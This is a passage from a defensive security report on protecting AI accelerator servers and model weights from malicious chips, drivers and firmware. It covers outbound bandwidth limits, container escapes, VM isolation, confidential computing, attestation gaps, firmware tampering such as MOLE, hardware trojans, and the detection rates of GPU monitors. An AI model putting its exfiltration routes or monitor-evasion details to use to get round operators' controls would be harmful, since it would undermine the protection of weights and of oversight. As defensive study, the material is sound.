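| Traffic that the host did not record | A direct transfer from accelerator memory, or a BMC sharing the port | Whether the hardware address on the traffic belongs to the BMC |

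If the operator finds no innocent cause, they can block the connection at the firewall outside the host, save the recorded traffic and keep the server running until investigators have copied its memory. Restarting could erase the evidence, since malicious code may exist only in host or GPU memory.

Monitoring also has to continue long enough to catch a compromised component that stays dormant at first. Flow and DNS records take up much less space than full traffic recordings, so an operator can keep them for a year or more. If researchers later publish an address that a malicious driver used, the operator can search the old records for it.

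### Speed limits at AI laboratories

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these egress bandwidth controls as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new measures. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

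Anthropic says it takes this approach because the large size of the weights helps the defender and unusual bandwidth use gives the security team something to detect and block. Introducing the limits also forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to incidents. Other operators might get this benefit before they set any strict limit.

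The announcement doesn't give the limits or any test results, so it shows that a leading laboratory adopted the method but not how well it worked. Anthropic's security standard at the time excluded sophisticated insiders and attackers with the resources of a state, so it would not cover a chip altered on a government's orders. The speed limit could still slow the theft, because the weights are the same size whoever steals them.

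Anthropic also requires a second person to approve an employee's access to weights, which makes it harder to steal weights with one employee's account. But a malicious driver could wait until an approved job loads the weights and then read them, so this control can't replace a limit on outbound traffic.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter controls. Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND Corporation, means protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. The standard keeps weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building, and allows only approved and signed code to run there. The operator sets the limit on outbound data according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects. Transfers above that limit must go on encrypted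 physical media. The wider network around the enclaves has no external connections.

The standard saves bandwidth by keeping data-intensive work inside the enclave and sending out only the necessary results. For example, a server can send a model's answer without the intermediate reasoning that preceded it. The limits are awkward for companies that train one model across several sites, because those sites need to exchange a lot of data. Thiergart and colleagues describe a target, which is not evidence that any laboratory has met it.

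Operators can calculate a limit on outbound speed from the time they would need to notice a theft. Suppose a company would need 30 days and wants an intruder to get no more than 1% of a 1 TB model in that time. That is 10 GB, so the average outbound speed can't exceed about 31 kbit/s.

A busy server may need more than this. If it writes 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, its answers alone take up 320 kbit/s. At that speed, sending out 1 TB would take about 290 days, which still gives the defender plenty of time. But if 100 such servers have the same limit and each sends a different part of the model, the theft would take less than three days. The operator therefore needs a limit on the total traffic leaving the site as well as on each server.

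The limit also needs a margin, because a less precise copy of a model can be several times smaller and still be useful. Thiergart and colleagues' approach assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the host, and the standard calls for other controls where this isn't true. For example, a small model on a busy service might produce answers that add up to the size of its weights within days, so a limit high enough for the service to work would protect the weights poorly.

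### How exposed monitoring software revealed B300s in China

In October 2026, Lava reported that it had found 32 Nvidia B300 GPUs, a model under strict US export controls, at internet addresses that location databases placed in China. Ordinary monitoring software had published the information, so the researchers didn't need a hidden function in the chips.

The software was DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that reads a GPU's temperature, load, memory use, power consumption and errors, and makes them available over the network for monitoring systems such as Prometheus to collect. It also reports each GPU's exact model and unique identifier. The exposed servers returned all of this unencrypted and without requiring a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

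Across four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 exposed servers with over 12,000 GPUs, belonging to nearly 300 organisations. The United States had the most, with 5,274 GPUs. For China, Help Net Security gives 1,967 GPUs and The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) gives 4,724, and neither explains the difference. The 4,724 included 374 GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300.

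Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* places the 32 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. The Information first reported this, and Lava's post doesn't name the carrier. An address in a carrier's network may belong to one of its customers, so the chips' location doesn't show that China Telecom owned or operated them.

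Lava also cautioned that the location was not definitive, because the traffic might have passed through a proxy or VPN. It said the finding didn't establish that anyone had broken export rules. The GPU doesn't sign the exporter's readings, so they are weaker evidence of a chip's identity than attestation. The finding is still a good reason to investigate those machines.

Nvidia didn't deny the finding. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved the diversion of "less than one half of one percent" of controlled US products. That figure concerns the scale of smuggling and doesn't explain these 32 chips.

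Lava's scanner started the connections to the exposed servers, and the monitoring tool replied. Many firewalls automatically allow replies to connections they have let in, so strict rules for outbound connections would not have prevented the leak. The operator also has to block unapproved inbound connections, as NIST's rule requires.

About a quarter of the exposed hosts also had diagnostic pages that an attacker could flood with requests until the exporter ran out of memory and crashed. Nvidia rated the severity of this flaw (CVE-2026-47483) 8.2 out of 10 and fixed it in version 4.8.2. A crash would stop the operator from monitoring the GPUs and could slow other work on the server, but the flaw didn't give the attacker control of the host.

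Lava also found 12,096 servers exposing Node Exporter, a separate tool that reports on a server's hardware and operating system. One server's output identified its Dell model, operating system version, firmware and an active 400 Gb/s network port. An attacker can compare such details with lists of known flaws to choose how to break in.

The problem also affects AMD, which confirmed that its Device Metrics Exporter was reachable on every network interface by default, without a login. Trend Micro's *Observability Exposed* notes that Prometheus's security guidelines don't treat metrics as secret. This helps to explain why so many operators leave them open. Metrics may be harmless inside a company, but on the public internet they can reveal what hardware the company has and how heavily that hardware is used.

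Operators can prevent these leaks by updating the exporters, making them listen only on a private network and letting only the monitoring system connect. In rented data centres, the provider and its customers also have to agree who is responsible. Voltage Park, which rents out GPUs, had the largest group of exposed machines and told the researchers that its customers had installed all the exposed copies of DCGM Exporter and most of those of Node Exporter. A provider can scan its own address ranges from outside and warn customers, as Voltage Park's security team did after Lava's report.

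### Blind spots to close

- *Other machines on the site.* A server with no internet access may still be able to reach a storage server or an administrator's computer that has it. The operator should limit and log traffic between internal networks, and keep AI servers away from machines with unrestricted internet access.
- *Approved destinations.* A few bytes in an otherwise normal message are very hard to detect. Internal mirrors and relays reduce the number of outside services that could receive them.
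- *Answers to users.* A model's answers have to leave the site, and a compromised host could alter them. A gateway on a separate machine can limit their length and format and record how much data each account receives.
- *Cluster traffic.* Ordinary flow records may not cover InfiniBand. If the cluster network has a gateway, the operator needs a way to log and limit what crosses it.
- *New equipment.* A replacement network card, an extra cable or a reset BMC can open a route that the original rules don't cover. Repeating the exfiltration tests after maintenance would catch many of these mistakes.

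## Isolate the host

Isolation limits what a compromised component can reach before network monitoring would show data leaving the host. The accelerator and its driver need to be inside the same boundary, because an attacker can get past a barrier around only one of them by using the other.

| Isolation | If the chip is malicious | If the driver is malicious | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | No protection | No protection | Very little |
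| Virtual machine with its own accelerator | The chip can reach only that virtual machine's memory | The driver controls only that virtual machine | A separate system to maintain, and accelerators that customers can't share |
| Confidential virtual machine | As above, and less of the memory is open to the chip | As above | A small slowdown if well configured |
| Separate machine behind a gateway | Files and passwords on other machines stay out of reach | The same | Another server, and a gateway to maintain |
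| Air gap | The chip can't send anything out over a network | The same | Manual updates and no remote access |

### Containers share the host's kernel and driver

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and the kernel gives it a restricted view of the machine's files, processes and network. Containers start quickly and hardly slow a program down, so AI companies use them heavily. But all containers on a host share one kernel, and all those that use an Nvidia GPU share the driver inside it. A malicious driver can therefore read the contents of every container. Containers also don't restrict a malicious chip, because they have no effect on DMA.

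If the operator hasn't given a container extra privileges, it restricts ordinary software, such as a tampered library or a management agent, but even this protection has failed repeatedly.

Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects containers to the host's GPUs, and parts of it run on the host with administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) that the security company reported to Nvidia in May 2025. One of the toolkit's privileged helper programs accepted settings from the container, so an attacker who got a host to run a malicious container could take full control of that host. On a shared cloud server, the attacker could then have stolen other customers' data and models.

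Nvidia published its bulletin on 15 July 2025. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who can't update can switch off the helper instead. In a July 2025 assessment included in MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-23266*, the US agency CISA listed no known exploitation but rated the technical impact as total. According to Wiz, the attack works whether or not the host is exposed to the internet, because it arrives inside the container. So a site with no network connection is also at risk if it imports containers from outside.

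Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before, and another followed in 2026. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the 2026 flaw 8.5 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) and says it might let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed.

Other software that containers depend on has had similar problems. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three flaws in runC, which Docker uses to run containers. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* (2026) reports a Linux kernel flaw, caused by one wrong exclamation mark, that let an ordinary user escape a container and become administrator. Developers fixed it in February 2026, but a security company published a full technical description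 in June, which put hosts that were still unpatched in much more danger.

Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. This overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug that might affect security. But an attacker needs only one exploitable bug to escape a container. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, and the researchers Cybernews cites give similar advice for untrusted programs.

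### A virtual machine moves the driver out of the host

A virtual machine, or guest, behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. A program on the host called the hypervisor runs it. To give a guest an accelerator:

1. The host's operating system leaves the accelerator alone and never loads the manufacturer's driver.
2. The hypervisor sets up the IOMMU so that the accelerator can reach only the guest's memory.
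3. The guest starts, finds the accelerator and loads the driver into its own kernel.

A malicious driver then has full control of the guest but not of the host or other guests. To reach them, it would need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor.

The second step also makes the IOMMU useful against a company that supplies both the chip and the driver. On an ordinary host the driver can widen the chip's access, but here the hypervisor sets the limit and the driver can't change it. Even if a malicious chip and driver cooperate, they are still confined to the guest. No simpler measure protects against both.

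Administrators call this arrangement passthrough, which is easily confused with the IOMMU's pass-through mode, the setting that removes its protection.

Hypervisors commonly open all of the guest's memory to the assigned device, whereas a well-configured ordinary host opens only the buffers that the driver requests. A malicious chip may therefore be able to read more of the guest's memory than it could of an ordinary host's. The operator should give the guest only what the current job needs and keep passwords and access keys out of it.

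Three other gaps need attention:

- *Direct PCIe traffic.* Where a switch joins the accelerator directly to a network card, as in the B300, the operator has to assign both to the same guest or have the switch block traffic between them.
- *The BMC.* Its side connection to the accelerator bypasses the hypervisor, so the virtual machine does nothing to protect it.
- *Shared accelerators.* Nvidia's software for dividing one GPU among several guests includes a Virtual GPU Manager that runs on the host, which puts the manufacturer's code back where the operator was trying to remove it. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* covers a memory flaw that affected both the Linux driver and this manager. Assigning whole accelerators avoids the problem.

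The main drawbacks are administrative. Each guest needs its own operating system and driver updates, and the host can no longer monitor the GPU through its own driver. Operators should measure any loss of speed on their own workload.

### Firmware could pass from one tenant to the next

A cloud customer with administrator rights in a virtual machine can send almost any command to the accelerator assigned to it. If the customer managed to alter the firmware stored on the card, deleting the virtual machine wouldn't undo the change, and the next customer would receive a compromised accelerator.

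*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studies the security features of Nvidia's H100. Its threat model includes an attacker replacing the card's firmware or moving the GPU between virtual machines, but the paper doesn't demonstrate either attack.

Nvidia's main defence is secure boot, in which each of the chip's control processors runs only firmware with a valid signature. The GSP's firmware is also less of a concern because the driver supplies a new copy when it starts the GPU. But some data remains on the card. For example, Gu and colleagues note that the card can store its confidential-mode setting in a small permanent memory, and that the setting takes effect after the next reset. A reset alone therefore doesn't prove that the card is clean. Between customers, the provider should erase the GPU's memory, reinstall the stored firmware from a trusted copy and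 check the card's signed measurements.

### Confidential computing protects the tenant from the operator

Confidential computing is for customers who don't trust whoever runs the server. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system and hypervisor never receive. On their own, they protect only the work done on the CPU.

A GPU has to decrypt data to compute with it, so Nvidia extended the protection to its accelerators, starting with the H100. The driver in the guest and the GPU agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt data that crosses PCIe. The GPU also blocks the host from reading its memory and most of its control settings. The guest checks the GPU's attestation before sending any data.

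Confidential computing treats the host as hostile and the accelerator as trustworthy. A malicious chip would receive the model, the prompts and the keys to decrypt them, and could still produce a valid signature. A malicious driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine, would also have the keys. The customer also relies on Nvidia to issue the certificates, sign the firmware and publish the reference values, so confidential computing doesn't protect against a malicious Nvidia.

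On the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested, the GPU couldn't use DMA on a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine had to copy data to a shared area first. A malicious chip there would get what the driver sent it but not the rest of the virtual machine's memory. Newer processor features, known as trusted I/O, let an approved device access private memory directly, which is faster but gives up this protection against a malicious chip.

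Some research designs treat the GPU as entirely untrusted. *PipeLLM* (2024) mentions one of them, Soter, which uses confidential computing on the CPU but was designed for small devices outside data centres.

Nvidia's protection has gaps even against the host. Gu and colleagues probed the H100's control settings and found that confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 locations still returned values, and Nvidia hasn't documented what most of them do. Commands to the GSP were encrypted, but information about the queue that held them wasn't, so a hostile host could follow the GPU's activity and might be able to make it repeat, skip or reorder commands. Some transfers also revealed their size through how long they took. These leaks mostly reveal what the GPU is doing, not the data itself, but the researchers couldn't check how CUDA protects its own transfers because Nvidia doesn't publish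 that code.

Cost used to be a common objection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared ordinary and confidential virtual machines on one server with eight B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running language models, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Running language models, badly configured | 30–40% |
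| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Nearly all of the slowdown came from communication, not computation. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that sent 181 commands for every step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. Combining the commands into one prepared batch cut the slowdown to 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data with one another.

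Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

### Put the untrusted device on its own machine

A defender who suspects the chip or its driver can treat the accelerator like an untrusted machine on a network. *Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch* (Angel, Wahby and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to USB devices, which can attack a computer by sending malformed data or posing as a keyboard.

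Cinch connects the USB hardware to an untrusted virtual machine, called the red machine, and the IOMMU restricts the hardware's DMA to that machine's memory. The user works on a protected blue machine. All USB traffic between the two machines goes through a gateway program, which can block, correct or log each message. The gateway checks that messages follow the USB standard, compares them with known attacks and enforces rules about which devices the user allows.

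The researchers tried 18 attacks based on published flaws in Windows and Linux. Cinch blocked 16 at the first attempt and the other two after the researchers added signatures for them. They had already written 12 rules for specific Linux flaws in the test, which makes this result less impressive. In a harder test, some co-authors who worked separately from Cinch's developers invented new attacks, and by the last round they had read Cinch's source code. Cinch stopped 18 of their 23 attacks, and 19 once the developers responded. The remaining four changed form each time to avoid recognition.

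| Measurement | Direct connection | Through Cinch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of reading from a fast USB 3 drive | 3.4 Gbit/s | 2.1 Gbit/s |
| CPU use during the transfer | 5.6% | 38.2% |
| Memory use during the transfer | 9 MB | 207 MB |

Even with encryption, a message took less than 2.5 milliseconds to travel from the blue machine to a USB network adapter and back, which is fast enough for a keyboard or mouse.

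Angel and colleagues assumed that drivers might contain mistakes but weren't malicious, and they left most of the USB drivers on the blue machine. Anyone who distrusts an accelerator's driver has to move all of it to the red machine. Putting the gateway on the accelerator's PCIe connection, as Cinch does for USB, would also slow everything down. Each of the B300's fastest network ports carries 800 Gb/s, about 380 times the speed Cinch reached.

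The gateway works much better between the application and the model. The accelerators, driver, CUDA and model go on one server, while documents, passwords and user accounts stay on another. The gateway passes only prompts in one direction and answers in the other, and it limits their length. Text uses little bandwidth, so the delay should be small compared with the time the model needs to answer. A malicious chip or driver could still read the model and every prompt, but not files that nobody sent to that server.

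The separation works only if the accelerator server has no other route out, including through its BMC. It also depends on how the other server uses the model's answers. If a program there automatically runs code that the model writes, a malicious accelerator could change the code and attack that server through the gateway. Cinch had a similar weakness, since a gateway that checks the form of a message can't always tell whether its content is harmful.

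Two virtual machines on one computer can provide this separation cheaply, but both depend on the hypervisor. Using two physical servers removes that dependence. The method works better for answering questions with a trained model than for training one, because the training data has to go to the accelerator server anyway.

### Separate networks and air gaps

An accelerator server on a separate network can exchange data with a few other machines but has no route to the internet or the organisation's main network. An air-gapped server has no network connection to the outside. Either arrangement has to include the BMC port and the cluster network, since a server with its BMC connected to the office network isn't isolated.

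An air gap removes the network routes for sending data out and blocks remote commands, but a malicious chip or driver can still read data or activate on a preset date.

The operator then has to bring in by hand what a connected server would download:

- *Updates.* Staff download drivers, firmware and containers on a connected computer, check their signatures and test them on a spare server before carrying them inside. Write-once discs are safer than USB sticks because a compromised server can't add stolen data to a finished disc. Updates will arrive late, so the operator needs to know which security fixes can't wait.
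- *Licences.* Some software stops working or loses features if it can't contact a licence server. The operator should confirm before buying that the supplier offers a licence server or file for use inside the isolated network.
- *Attestation.* The GPU doesn't need a network to sign its measurements. But in the process Gu and colleagues describe, the software that checks them contacts two Nvidia services, one for reference values and one to learn whether Nvidia has withdrawn a certificate. In principle, staff can carry in the reference files, which Nvidia signs. Information about withdrawn certificates will only be as recent as the last delivery.

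Removable media are the most obvious remaining weakness. Angel and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as the best-known attack delivered by USB, and they also cite USB sticks that secretly copied data. An operator can disable unused USB ports and log every disc or drive that enters or leaves.

An air gap doesn't stop staff with access from carrying data out. Requiring two people to be present for any copying makes this harder. Computers can also leak small amounts of data through physical signals such as sound or radio, which matters mainly at the most sensitive sites.

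A chip can also do harm without sending anything, for example by ruining a model's accuracy, as the GPUBreach attack did. An air-gapped operator could miss such sabotage for a long time because network traffic would look normal. Repeating a sample of the work on hardware from another manufacturer would help catch it.

### Choosing for three kinds of host

**On a shared cloud server**, the most likely attacker is another customer, so each customer should get a virtual machine with its own whole accelerators. Customers can use containers inside their virtual machines, but containers shouldn't be the only barrier between customers. On a host where several customers share a kernel, the GPUBreach attack could give one of them control over all the others. In a customer's own virtual machine, it would give that customer administrator rights they probably already have. CyberInsider reports that the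 researchers notified Google, AWS and Microsoft, and that Google paid them a reward.

The provider also has to clean each accelerator before giving it to another customer. Confidential computing is worth offering to customers who worry about the provider's staff, since it slows well-configured language models by only a few percent. None of these measures would stop a malicious chip from reading the data a customer gives it, so customers who suspect the manufacturer should keep their most sensitive data off the server.

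**A laboratory's weight store.** The computer that stores a laboratory's models doesn't need an accelerator, so the laboratory can keep the encrypted master copies on a server with no GPU or GPU driver. This keeps models that aren't in use away from both the accelerator and its driver at very little cost.

The accelerator servers receive only the model they're running, and a compromised chip or driver there can read it. The servers should connect only to the store, to one another and to a gateway for prompts and answers. The limit on outbound traffic then provides most of the protection. Virtual machines add a useful barrier between jobs. Confidential computing would make it harder for a dishonest administrator to copy a model from a running server, but it would noticeably slow training.

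A government may suspect that the manufacturer, or the state where it operates, has altered the chip or driver. Confidential computing doesn't protect against this because it requires trusting the manufacturer. If the data is secret, the accelerators belong on an air-gapped network. If staff elsewhere need to use them, the next best choice is separate physical servers and a gateway, and only data whose theft the government could tolerate should pass through it.

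The government should also have a second manufacturer's hardware to check important results. Broken or retired accelerators need as much care as documents. They shouldn't go back to the manufacturer for repair, because a malicious card could have stored data in its permanent memory, and returning the card would carry that data across the air gap.

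## Verify the driver, the firmware and the chip

Besides using isolation to limit the harm a bad component can do, a defender can try to verify whether the component is bad. How much an outsider can verify depends on the layer. With an Nvidia accelerator, anyone can read the kernel driver's source code. Outsiders can also confirm which firmware the chip is running, but they can't read that firmware's source. Examining the chip's circuits usually destroys the chip and rarely gives a conclusive answer.

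### The driver: check its origin, then read it

A buyer can first check the driver package's checksum and signature. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Comparing it with the value on the maker's website catches a damaged download, but an attacker who controls the website can replace both the file and the published value. A digital signature is harder to forge, although thieves can steal signing keys, as the signed malware of 2022 showed.

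Neither check examines what the driver does. GPUBreach exploited flaws in a genuine Nvidia driver, and the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the entire takeover takes under 20 seconds.

The source code reveals much more, and NVIDIA publishes it with every release for its Linux kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run in the kernel. The installer chooses these open modules by default, and GPUs from the Blackwell generation onwards, including those in the B300, work only with them. Some older GPUs can still use closed modules.

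Published source is useful only if the running driver was built from it, and Nvidia's installer contains precompiled modules. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce an identical file, the operator can compile the source and compare the result with Nvidia's copy. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because a different compiler version or an embedded date can cause one.

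An operator who can't get a match can install the modules they compiled themselves. NVIDIA instructs users to install everything except the kernel modules from its package, then build the modules from source code of the same version. The operator still has to trust the compiler. They also have to run NVIDIA's installer with administrator rights, so they should first try it on a disposable machine and list every file it adds.

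The rest of the driver package remains closed. When NVIDIA first released the source, it said the open modules work with the same firmware and user-level software (such as CUDA) as the closed ones.

| Part | Source published? | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Yes | What the code does, as far as a reader can follow it |
| User-level libraries, such as CUDA | No | Which files they open and which connections they make during a test |
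| Firmware that the driver loads | No | Whether it matches Nvidia's reference values |
| Start-up firmware stored on the card | No | Whether it matches Nvidia's reference values |

Reviewers of the kernel modules can look for code that reads the keyboard buffer, opens files or makes network connections without a good reason. They can also look for places where the driver uses values from the GPU without checking them, which made GPUBreach possible. The most valuable check may be how much host memory the driver opens to the GPU, because a sound driver and a strict IOMMU together limit what the closed firmware can reach.

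Gu and colleagues added logging to the open-source modules of the H100's driver, which let them intercept the driver's management commands to the GPU and decode 1,588 types of them. They couldn't do the same for the CUDA code because it is closed.

A review can also miss things in the code it covers. The attempted Linux backdoor of 2003 took only two lines. Drivers for ordinary network cards can exceed 20,000 lines, and an accelerator driver is far larger. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unexpected inputs, helps find flaws that reviewers overlook. One research team used it to find five previously unknown bugs in Nvidia's GPU driver, three in AMD's and two in Arm's, and the makers confirmed all ten. A review and fuzzing can make a hidden function in the kernel modules much less likely, but they can't rule out one that looks like a mistake.

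### The firmware: how secure boot and attestation work

On the H100, secure boot is a chain in which each stage checks the next, as Gu and colleagues describe:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor in the GPU, starts from permanent code that checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks it too.
2. The driver places the firmware for the GSP, the GPU's management processor, in host memory and tells the FSP where to find the first part.
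3. The FSP copies that first part, checks its signature and lets it run.
4. The first part copies the main GSP firmware into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

Gu and colleagues couldn't establish exactly how the GSP and the GPU's security processor, SEC2, start each other, because the hand-over happens inside the chip, where outsiders can't observe it.

Attestation then lets someone outside the GPU check the result. The program that does this is called the verifier, and the process works as follows:

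1. **Measurement.** The GPU computes a hash, a kind of checksum that is extremely hard to forge, for its firmware components and settings. Its report has room for 64 such records.
2. **Signature.** Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. The GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which signs the report.
3. **Identity.** The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a tampered driver can't substitute another, and asks Nvidia whether it has withdrawn any of the certificates.
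4. **Comparison.** The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads Nvidia's reference values for them. It checks Nvidia's signature on those values and compares them with the GPU's measurements. Any mismatch is a failure.

According to Asad and Grunseid, a GPU in confidential mode releases the session keys only after these certificates pass. The result also shows whether secure boot is on, as NVIDIA documents, and includes the chip's debugging status. A buyer should check both, because debugging functions can give access that a production chip shouldn't allow.

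### Attestation cannot show that the maker's code is benign

A pass shows only that the chip is running the maker's code. If Nvidia had put a backdoor in its official firmware, the reference values would match the backdoored firmware and every affected GPU would pass. A chip with a hidden circuit would pass too, because the measurements cover only firmware and settings.

Using another company's verification service doesn't remove the dependence on the device's maker. Intel describes a system with two independent verifiers, its own and Nvidia's, but Nvidia's service checks the GPU against Nvidia's reference values. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the company also both vouches for its networking products and supplies their reference values. To learn whether the firmware is benign, an independent auditor would have to read its source and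 confirm that it compiles to the file the GPU measured.

Passing Nvidia's attestation also doesn't show that the kernel driver is unmodified. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified kernel module and still passing attestation. The reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, and that the attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". So an operator has to verify the kernel module on the host. Linux can record a hash of each file it loads, or refuse to read a disk whose contents have changed. In a confidential virtual machine, CPU attestation can cover these measurements.

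IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows that Nvidia publishes separate reference values for each driver and firmware version. A genuine but old version with a known flaw may therefore still match its own values, so the operator should also compare the reported version with Nvidia's security bulletins.

Finally, attestation is reliable only if its keys stay secret. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could use cheap, widely available electronics to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers. The attacker could then run AI work without the protections of Nvidia's confidential computing. The keys came from the CPUs, so this doesn't show that anyone can extract a GPU's device key.

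### MOLE shows what unchecked firmware can do

*MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the small control processor in Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, accepted altered firmware without verifying it. That processor could also reach memory that a security system was protecting from the phone's operating system.

The attacker must already control the kernel, but then gains access to data that the kernel itself can't read. According to the summary of the attack in *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), the altered firmware could copy protected data at more than 40 MB/s and change the results of AI models while everything appeared normal. That speed is for copying data out of protected memory, and the attacker would still need a way to send it off the device.

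Lu and colleagues also criticise how the firmware reaches customers. It passes from Arm to device makers under confidentiality agreements and then to developers. Outsiders can't audit it because the source is closed. The Mali result doesn't transfer directly to Nvidia or AMD accelerators, because Nvidia has a security processor that verifies firmware and AMD doesn't allow modified firmware on its equivalent processor.

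Hasan's FAARM is a proposed defence for Mali GPUs. It puts the check in the secure monitor, a small layer of software with more privileges than the operating system:

1. The maker signs a package containing the firmware and its version number.
2. The operating system passes the package to the secure monitor, which checks the signature using a public key stored on the device.
3. The monitor rejects old versions, so that an attacker can't bring back firmware with a known flaw.
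4. It copies the firmware to the GPU's control processor and locks that memory so the operating system can't change it.

In Hasan's tests, verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average and locking took 0.22, for a total of 1.56. That is less than 2% of a GPU's start-up time, which Hasan puts at over 100 milliseconds. FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 to load an old version.

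Hasan got these results by emulating the whole system in software and never ran it on a GPU. They show that the checking logic works, but real hardware could be slower or have gaps in its memory lock. The version rule also has an apparent mistake that would be easy to fix. It accepts only firmware newer than the last version it accepted, so the same firmware would fail at the next restart. A more basic limit is that FAARM trusts the maker's signature, so it can't detect a backdoor the maker put in the firmware.

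### The chip: why a hardware trojan is hard to rule out

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It usually has a trigger and a payload that does the harm, such as leaking a key or disabling a protection.

Ordinary factory tests look for random manufacturing faults. They feed the chip inputs and check the outputs, so they would reveal a trojan only if one of the inputs happened to trigger it. If the trigger is a single 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A trigger that depends on a sequence of values or a long countdown could be even harder to find.

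Imaging doesn't depend on the trigger. A laboratory opens the package, grinds the chip away layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the design. This has several problems:

- *Scale.* An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and a trojan may need only a few extra parts scattered among them.
- *Something to compare with.* The buyer doesn't normally have the design. If the designer added the trojan, the chip will match the design perfectly.
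- *Changes that add nothing.* Some trojans alter the thickness of a wire or the properties of a transistor, which may be hard to see in an image.
- *Destruction.* The laboratory learns about a chip that nobody can use any more, and the buyer installs different ones.

Researchers also measure a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions and compare them with those of a chip they trust. These tests leave the chip intact, but a small dormant circuit may change the readings less than normal variation between chips does. Finding a trustworthy chip is also hard when every chip comes from the same maker.

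Sampling makes destructive inspection more useful. If a fraction *p* of the chips in a large delivery are altered and a laboratory inspects *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows the sample size needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

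These figures assume that the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. If it recognised only half of the altered chips it inspected, it would need to inspect about twice as many chips. Sampling can show that widespread tampering at the factory or in transit is unlikely, especially if the laboratory has a trusted design to compare with. It is unlikely to catch an attacker who alters a handful of chips for one customer, and comparing samples with one another can't reveal a trojan that every chip contains.

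### Monitoring the component while it works

An operator can also monitor the accelerator for misbehaviour while it runs. Two research systems show what this monitoring can catch, but neither has been tested on a malicious accelerator.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) monitored programs on a GPU through its performance counters, which record events such as instructions executed and memory reads. It used small marker functions to split each run into segments and compared each segment with a recording of trusted runs of the same program. It raised an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

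They tested it on two Nvidia GPUs, a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060, against four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Average detection rate | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a GPU program to the attacker's code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping parts of an AI model to ruin its answers | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | 100% | 4% |

Some results were worse than the averages. For one very short sorting program, the system caught 87% of attacks and raised false alarms on 25% of normal runs, because the counters couldn't take enough readings. Even a 4% rate would produce about 40 false alarms in every 1,000 clean runs, a lot for a busy server.

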